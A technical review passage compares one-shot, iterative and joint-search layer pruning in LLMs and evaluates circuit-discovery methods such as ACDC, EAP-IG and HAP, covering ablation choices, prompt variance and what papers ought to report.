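| Share of blocks removed | One-shot (Shortened Llama) | Iterative (SLEB) | Joint search (EvoPress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7.68 | 6.51 | 6.41 |
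| 25% | 13.86 | 9.45 | 10.31 |
| 37.5% | 35.37 | 19.57 | 17.44 |
| 50% | 145.78 | 117.21 | 47.15 |

Iterative removal clearly beats one-shot removal here, and joint search has a large advantage only at 50%. Rescoring may not explain the whole difference between the first two columns, because SLEB used more than twice as much text for each evaluation, judging by the total processed. One-shot scoring took 8 minutes, SLEB 70 to 184, and EvoPress 31 to 58.

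### Evidence that rescoring matters little

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, conclude that iterative pruning has no benefit given the computation it requires. They removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six from Gemma2-2B-Instruct, and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks. They fine-tuned the model after every removal in the iterative version but only at the end in the one-shot version, so the two versions differed in how often the model was fine-tuned as well as in whether the layers were removed in steps.

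One of their two selection rules simply removes the last layers. It picks the same layers whether or not one rescores, so any difference must come from the extra fine-tuning. In Llama, that difference was about 2 percentage points. The other rule uses a gradient estimate, the Taylor score, which can change after each removal. These are its results when the fine-tuning method was LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights:

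| Model | One-shot | Several layers at a time | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Gemma2-2B-Instruct | 50.7% | 45.6% | 49.5% |

Neither one-shot nor iterative removal is consistently better. When Lu and colleagues instead fine-tuned only Llama's last few layers, iterative removal by the Taylor score reached 37.5%, against 57.0% for one-shot removal. They attribute the gap to too much training, which can erase what a model learned earlier. But the same training schedule did no harm when they removed the last layers, so the choice of layers probably also contributed.

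In another of their tests, calculating the Taylor score from 30 calibration samples (the texts used to score the layers) instead of 10 raised accuracy from 36% to 55%. Rescoring made a smaller difference than this in every LoRA run.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, studied the effect of calibration more systematically. They removed seven or nine layers, without fine-tuning, from three models with about 8 billion parameters each (LLaMA3, LLaMA3.1 and Qwen3). They compared seven search methods, including one-shot removal, iterative removal and several more elaborate searches. They calibrated each method with either perplexity on general web text or a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answers to commonsense questions.

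Switching from one set-up to the other changed average perplexity by a factor of ten to a thousand or more, while switching search methods mostly changed it by less than a factor of ten. The set-up also affected which layers were removed. Scoring by perplexity mostly removed a run of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the model, whereas scoring by answers removed layers that were more spread out.

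For accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, however, the search method mattered about as much. Average accuracy changed by up to 5.76 points with the set-up and up to 7.51 points with the search method. The claim in the paper's subtitle that calibration matters more than search is therefore too broad. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each condition with only one random seed and that they changed the data and the objective together, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

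In their results, iterative removal, which rescores the layers after each removal, was more accurate than one-shot removal in seven of twelve cases. The average gain was only 0.1 points when they scored layers by perplexity, but 2.6 points when they scored them by answers. Most of the 2.6-point gain came from Qwen3, where rescoring added 5.6 points with seven layers removed and 6.8 with nine. More elaborate searches didn't reliably do better. On LLaMA3 with seven layers removed, iterative removal took 54 minutes and reached 60.7%, while beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at each step, took almost four hours and reached 60.1%. One-shot removal took 9 minutes and reached 58.0%.

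### When rescoring helps

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found a larger benefit. They score each block by the share of above-chance accuracy the model loses without it, delete the least relevant block, and then score the rest again.

On a set of mathematics problems, the scores of Mistral-7B's blocks changed considerably as blocks were removed. Several blocks looked harmful in the intact model because removing any one of them raised accuracy. Once one of these, block 23, was removed, some of the others became neutral or useful. Block 31 became less important, perhaps because it had been correcting errors that block 23 introduced. Block 17 went from moderately to highly important once later blocks were gone. Removing eight blocks by their initial scores left an accuracy of 0.22, while removing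 eight with rescoring left 0.44. Hinostroza and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same data they used to choose the blocks, so the figures may exaggerate the advantage of rescoring on new problems.

For each of eight benchmarks, a fairer test used the training questions to remove a quarter of LLaMA3-8B and then measured accuracy on separate test questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight benchmarks for each of seven scores.

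| Score | One-shot | Iterative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 60.6% | 67.5% | +6.9 |
| Change in size of the model's output | 53.1% | 59.5% | +6.4 |
| Change in direction of the model's output | 51.8% | 57.6% | +5.8 |
| Taylor score | 49.0% | 52.4% | +3.4 |
| Change in the distribution of predictions | 54.7% | 57.4% | +2.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 59.9% | 59.5% | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 55.5% | 54.9% | −0.6 |

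Rescoring helped with five of the seven scores. It made little difference with cosine similarity, which compares a block's input with its output and ignores what later blocks do with that output. Removing a block can't change this score for earlier blocks, and in practice it changed the scores of later ones only slightly. A score that barely changes when blocks are removed will select nearly the same blocks in one-shot and iterative pruning, so agreement between the two methods may reflect the score rather than a lack of interactions between blocks.

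Kim and colleagues also found almost no gain in accuracy from rescoring by perplexity. This result is harder to explain, because perplexity does depend on the whole model. Rescoring lowered perplexity on their calibration text in all six cases, by up to 19%, but among models pruned this way, those with lower perplexity tended to be slightly less accurate.

Even with the accuracy score, iterative removal did slightly or moderately worse on three benchmarks, though it did better on five. More than half of the average gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which accuracy rose from 52% to 84%. Without BoolQ, the average gain would be 3.3 points. Pruning a quarter of the model took 4.6 hours on average with the accuracy score, compared with 9 minutes with cosine similarity.

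### What carries over to circuits

The most useful result for circuit discovery is that separate scores work for small removals but fail for larger ones. Pruning experiments usually remove between an eighth and a half of the model, while tests of circuits remove far more. The IOI circuit's faithfulness test ablates 118 of 144 heads, and one of the larger circuits that ACDC found on that task keeps only 1.3% of the edges. So even if one-shot pruning matches iterative pruning when both remove a quarter of the layers, that is weak evidence that independent effects are good enough for choosing a circuit.

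The dependence on calibration probably applies to circuit finding as well. Circuit researchers also choose prompts and an output measure, and earlier experiments showed that both choices can change which components look important. A more thorough search optimises the chosen measure more closely, but this doesn't help if the measure doesn't capture the behaviour in question.

Pruning is no longer comparable to circuit finding once the network is retrained. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models and found that the choice of layers mattered when half were removed but hardly mattered when a quarter were. In the latter case, even models that had lost random layers were competitive, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that a careful search isn't worth the effort. But a circuit that works only after further training isn't evidence of how the original model worked, because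 the training may have created the mechanism. Adjusting the remaining weights causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In the two-weight example, Optimal Brain Surgeon produces a network with a weight of 1.9, which the original network didn't have. Edge Pruning avoids the problem because it doesn't change the weights, and optimal ablation is an intermediate case because it uses fitted constants.

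The two fields also treat redundant and harmful parts differently. If two layers can do the same job, an engineer can delete either one and has no reason to record that deleting the other would have worked equally well. If a layer lowers accuracy, as block 23 of Mistral did on mathematics problems, deleting it improves the model. An explanation of the original model has to include both redundant layers and the harmful one, because all three affect what the model does or how it responds to damage.

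## Comparing the circuits that different procedures return

Circuit researchers have no agreed measure for comparing removal procedures, whereas engineers can choose between one-shot and iterative pruning by measuring which smaller network performs better. Independent scores do better on some measures of circuits, and sequential removal does better on others. Most of the comparisons also change several things besides the removal procedure.

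### Agreement with a reference circuit

An early comparison favoured independent scores. Syed and colleagues ran EAP and ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand (IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than), and used those circuits as the reference. They ran ACDC with both KL divergence and the task's own measure, because EAP can't use KL divergence. For each method they varied the number of edges kept, then plotted the share of reference edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. EAP had the largest area on two tasks, and ACDC on the third.

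More recent figures are closer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives two sets of results, with areas of 0.956 and 0.979 for ACDC, 0.949 and 0.975 for EAP-IG, and 0.896 and 0.960 for EAP. In both sets, EAP-IG is closer to ACDC than to EAP, the other gradient method.

A large area under the curve can be misleading, because nearly all of a model's edges lie outside any given circuit. Suppose a model has 32,000 edges and the reference circuit has 300. A method that recovers 270 of these and wrongly includes 1% of the edges outside the circuit looks excellent on the curve, but it returns 270 correct edges and 317 wrong ones. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, a method based on graph learning had a similar area to the other methods but recovered fewer true edges when its circuit was limited to the size of the reference circuit.

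The reference circuit may also be wrong, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. The IOI circuit failed its discoverers' own completeness test, so a method that found a missing part would score lower for it.

### Behaviour at equal size

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared how well circuits found by ACDC and EAP-IG perform a recall task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractor words and then the first five again, and should produce the sixth. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, ranked the edges by EAP-IG for the same models and sets of words, and kept as many of the top-ranked edges as ACDC had kept. They tested both kinds of circuit on held-out sequences, with all edges outside the circuit carrying corrupted values.

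| Model | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Overlap of ACDC with EAP-IG | Overlap of ACDC with itself on new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to keep half of that accuracy. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found that EAP's circuits performed much worse than ACDC's at the same sparsity.

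Scoring methods by how much of a reference circuit they recover can rank them in the opposite order from scoring them by how well their circuits reproduce the behaviour. Suppose two chains of ten edges can each produce a behaviour alone, and the reference circuit contains all 20 edges. A method that misses one edge in each chain recovers 90% of the reference, but its circuit cannot produce the behaviour, while a method that finds only one whole chain recovers 50% and reproduces the behaviour completely. Sequential removal tends to leave a whole chain because it checks after each removal that the remaining edges still produce the behaviour.

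The Pythia experiment can't show how much of ACDC's advantage comes from removing edges in sequence. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that keeping the top-ranked edges can leave a disconnected set. This alone could ruin a circuit. Hanna and colleagues had better results with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, where a 2,000-edge circuit matched the full model on one task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) deals with disconnected edges by building EAP-IG circuits backwards from the output, deleting any disconnected parts and reporting how many edges remain.

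ACDC also differs from attribution methods in how it obtains each effect:

| | In the intact model | With earlier removals in place |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by ablating the edge | Exact patching | ACDC |
| Estimated from gradients | EAP | EAP, recalculated after each batch of removals |

A comparison of ACDC with EAP changes both the row and the column. Comparing ACDC with exact patching would isolate the effect of earlier removals. (EAP-IG doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it takes most of its gradients in a partly corrupted model.)

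### Overlap between methods

In the last two columns of the Pythia table, ACDC's circuits differ from EAP-IG's only somewhat more than they differ from one another. In Pythia-1.4B, two ACDC circuits found with different words share about 56% of their edges, while an ACDC circuit and an EAP-IG circuit share about 44%. But the two ACDC circuits perform the task equally well, while the EAP-IG circuit almost never succeeds and its accuracy is 86 points lower. The share of edges that two circuits have in common is therefore a poor guide to whether they behave alike.

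*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found far less agreement in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on a task of judging how one sentence relates to another. ACDC and two gradient methods were run on the same ten pairs of prompts, because ACDC was too slow for more. The overlap between ACDC's edges and each gradient method's edges was about a tenth of the overlap between the two gradient methods, but still 6.6 to 24.5 times the overlap expected by chance. The gradient methods probably share some errors, so their agreement isn't a neutral standard.

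### Joint, sequential and independent search on one model

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison. It studies a transformer that does symbolic regression, which means it reads numerical data and writes a formula that fits. The paper compares three ways of finding the heads and MLPs in the encoder that make the transformer write a particular operator, such as sin.

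**Joint search.** Their own method, PATCHES, samples whole sets of components and gradually shifts towards sets $C$ with a low value of

$$F(C) = |C| + 100\sum_i \max\big(0,\; T_i - S_i(C)\big),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of components, $S_i$ is a measure of performance and $T_i$ is the level required. Falling one percentage point short on accuracy costs as much as including one more component.

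**Sequential removal.** They also ran the alternating sweeps that Lan and colleagues used.

**Independent ranking.** They patched each component alone, ranked the components by the effect, and restored them in that order to a fully patched model until it performed well enough. (They call this direct logit attribution, a name that other researchers use for calculating a component's contribution to the logits without ablating anything.)

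Sequential removal gave larger circuits overall than PATCHES, and two of its circuits failed on 400 held-out formulas, while the corresponding PATCHES circuits passed. Independent ranking did worst, needing nearly every component. For sin with mean ablation, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, although PATCHES had found a working circuit of 57. Gradient error can't explain this, because the independent effects came from actual patching.

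Van Breda and Acar attribute the larger sequential circuits to early removals that the search can't undo, as when removing P forces it to keep both Q and R. The amount of searching may also have contributed to the difference in size. PATCHES samples many complete sets, and running the sequential sweeps in several orders might have reduced the difference. PATCHES also ends with its own sequential pass, though this rarely removes anything. The circuits contain 40–78% of the components, so they are not very selective. Only 13 of the 28 circuits that PATCHES found passed all the tests.

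### Filtering by attribution and then pruning

Some researchers combine the two approaches, using attribution to discard most edges quickly and a slower method to choose among the rest. Syed and colleagues ran EAP and then ACDC on the Docstring task, and recovered the reference circuit better than with EAP alone. The 2025 framework HAP runs EAP and then Edge Pruning, which trains the masks for all the remaining edges together instead of removing edges one by one. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* compares HAP with EAP alone and Edge Pruning alone on IOI in GPT-2 small, using the same GPU and removing about 94% of the edges each time.

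| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 s |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 s |

HAP takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and loses little accuracy. It also keeps all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP drops at this sparsity. The HAP paper says EAP drops them because they work together and so have low individual importance. But in exact measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, S-inhibition head 8.6 had the largest noising score of all 144 heads. EAP's low scores may instead come from gradient error or from dividing a head's importance among many edges.

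A filter is safe only if it keeps every component the second stage might need. In the toy network, EAP would filter out both A and B, and the second stage could not bring them back. HAP uses a very low EAP threshold for this reason, but no threshold above zero would keep a completely dormant backup.

### What the MIB benchmark measures

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB so that a comparison wouldn't depend on the size of one circuit. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness ratio of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, the benchmark's two summaries are

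$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

CPR is the performance measure used in earlier sections, and CMD is the distance between circuit and model. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, its CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. But its CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

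In practice, the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the results with straight lines. Sizes of 20% and above carry about 85% of the weight, while those of 5% and below carry only 7%. ACDC's circuits in the four larger Pythia models contain 3–12% of the edges, so a method could fail badly at those sizes and still have a good CPR. ACDC would also need a separate run for each of the ten sizes.

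Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask-learning methods did best on their benchmark. Exact scores don't always beat estimated ones there. In Edin and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, exact edge patching had a lower CPR than EAP-IG. Exact patching doesn't use gradients, so gradient error can't explain its lower score. The reason is probably that an edge's effect in the intact model is a poor guide to its effect in a small circuit.

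The benchmark also includes a model trained to perform IOI with a known circuit, which avoids the problem of an imperfect reference. But a high score there shows only that a method ranks the right edges highly in that one model.

### Every test of a circuit is a joint ablation

Researchers remove everything outside the circuit to test faithfulness, and the circuit itself in a knockout test. A procedure has an advantage when the test repeats the operation it used to choose the components. Take three circuits of three components from the toy network, whose full output is 6:

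| Procedure | Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output after removing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ranking | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| Sequential removal with an 80% floor | A, C, D | 5 | 4 |
| Shapley ranking | A, B, C | 3 | 1 |

Sequential removal does best on faithfulness, where a high output is good, and worst on the knockout test, where a low output is good. Each removal it accepted was of a component outside the final circuit, and it never tested the network without that circuit. The same split appears in trained models. JuntaLearner, which removes the chosen heads during training, did better than MAttr on knockout damage, while MAttr, which keeps them, had the higher CPR.

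ACDC has this advantage in the Pythia experiment. After its last accepted removal, the circuit runs with corrupted values on all other edges, and the accuracy test runs it the same way on new sequences. The ACDC circuits also passed the knockout test, with accuracy falling to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. But this test may be easy to pass on a copying task, since breaking one essential link could be enough to stop the copying.

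Miller and colleagues add two tests that start from a corrupted run. Restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not. Restoring the circuit is a more lenient test than corrupting the rest of a clean run, because clean signals from the restored components can also travel along edges outside the circuit.

### Differences that come from the ablation method

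Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely one divides the model
- whether one ablates components or edges
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether one corrupts a clean run or restores a corrupted one
- whether one changes the circuit or everything else

Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of ablation choices. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues' choices gave a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the median score well above 100%, while ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

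Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a similar choice in Pythia-1.4B. They took the edges common to all their word-frequency conditions and kept either only those edges or every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one of them. Accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with the second method, a difference almost as large as the gap between ACDC and EAP-IG.

These choices can also determine which circuit is correct. One compiled Tracr model calculates the share of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only information about position. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it because positions are the same in every prompt. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, subnetwork probing and the gradient-based HISP using resample ablation or an approximation of it, but compared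 the results with the circuit for zero ablation. They also scored edges with ACDC but whole components with the other two methods. When Miller and colleagues matched both the type of ablation and the unit scored on two Tracr models, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. The earlier ranking of the methods on these models was therefore not evidence about removal order. The equal results don't show that order is unimportant in trained models either, because most Tracr programs have essentially no interactions.

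Van Breda and Acar changed the replacement value while keeping the search method fixed. With accuracy as the measure, PATCHES found a circuit of 50 components for the logarithm under mean ablation and 84 under resample ablation. Resample ablation also made the knockout test impossible for addition, because the model still had "+" among its top three predictions 99% of the time with every encoder component patched. Removing any circuit would therefore leave the behaviour largely intact.

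### Differences that come from the prompts

The choice of prompts can change a circuit even when everything else stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 samples with replacement from each set of prompts and ran EAP-IG on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones, so the amount of variation depends on the resampling method.

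Better estimates would remove only part of this variation. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the average effect, and the standard deviation of its EAP score was often larger than the average score. For any method that averages effects over a limited set of prompts and then applies a cut-off, whether a borderline edge is included can therefore depend on which prompts are used.

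Some of the instability is among circuits that match the full model too poorly to be accepted. On IOI in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, different settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, whose predictions differed from the full model's on about 70–80% of prompts. Replacing one or two edges greatly changes the overlap between circuits this small. The results for GPT-2 small look more consistent. Among 330 circuits found for the Greater-Than task with many combinations of settings, only 464 of 32,491 edges ever appeared, though just seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

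Méloux and colleagues tested only EAP and its variants, but ACDC's overlap with itself in the Pythia table shows that the circuits found by sequential removal vary too. Some of ACDC's variation does not come from the prompts. Renumbering the heads changed about half of a typical IOI circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues sometimes got slightly different circuits from the same data and random seed.

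### What a paper needs to report

A reader can attribute a changed circuit to the removal procedure only if they know that the model, prompts, output measure and all six ablation choices stayed the same. The paper should also state whether each method measured effects or estimated them from gradients. If the sequential method measured them and the independent one estimated them, the paper should also compare the sequential method with independent exact patching, at least on a model small enough to allow it.

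Circuit size should be the number of edges left after deleting disconnected parts. It is better to compare methods at several sizes than at one, because a method that fails with 3% of the edges may do well with 15%. For a sequential method, a paper should give the order of tests, the acceptance rule and the number of model runs, so that readers can tell whether a better result comes from the procedure or from a longer search.

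Comparing procedures also requires a baseline for how much each one's circuits vary between runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits for rarer and more common words in Pythia-1.4B. These circuits had an average overlap of 0.37, but circuits found with different words of the same frequency overlapped by only 0.39, so the low overlap is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Researchers can measure this baseline by rerunning each procedure on new prompts and, for sequential methods, in different orders.

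Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Running that many resamples is feasible with EAP but not always with ACDC, which took up to 3.5 hours per run on the Pythia models, so 100 runs could take about two weeks. Bayat Makou and colleagues were able to detect small differences in most of their models with three runs per condition.

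A paper should report both the output of the circuit alone (faithfulness) and the model's output after the circuit is removed (the knockout test), on prompts that neither procedure used. If a sequential method does better only on faithfulness, its circuit may be missing backup components that the knockout test would detect.
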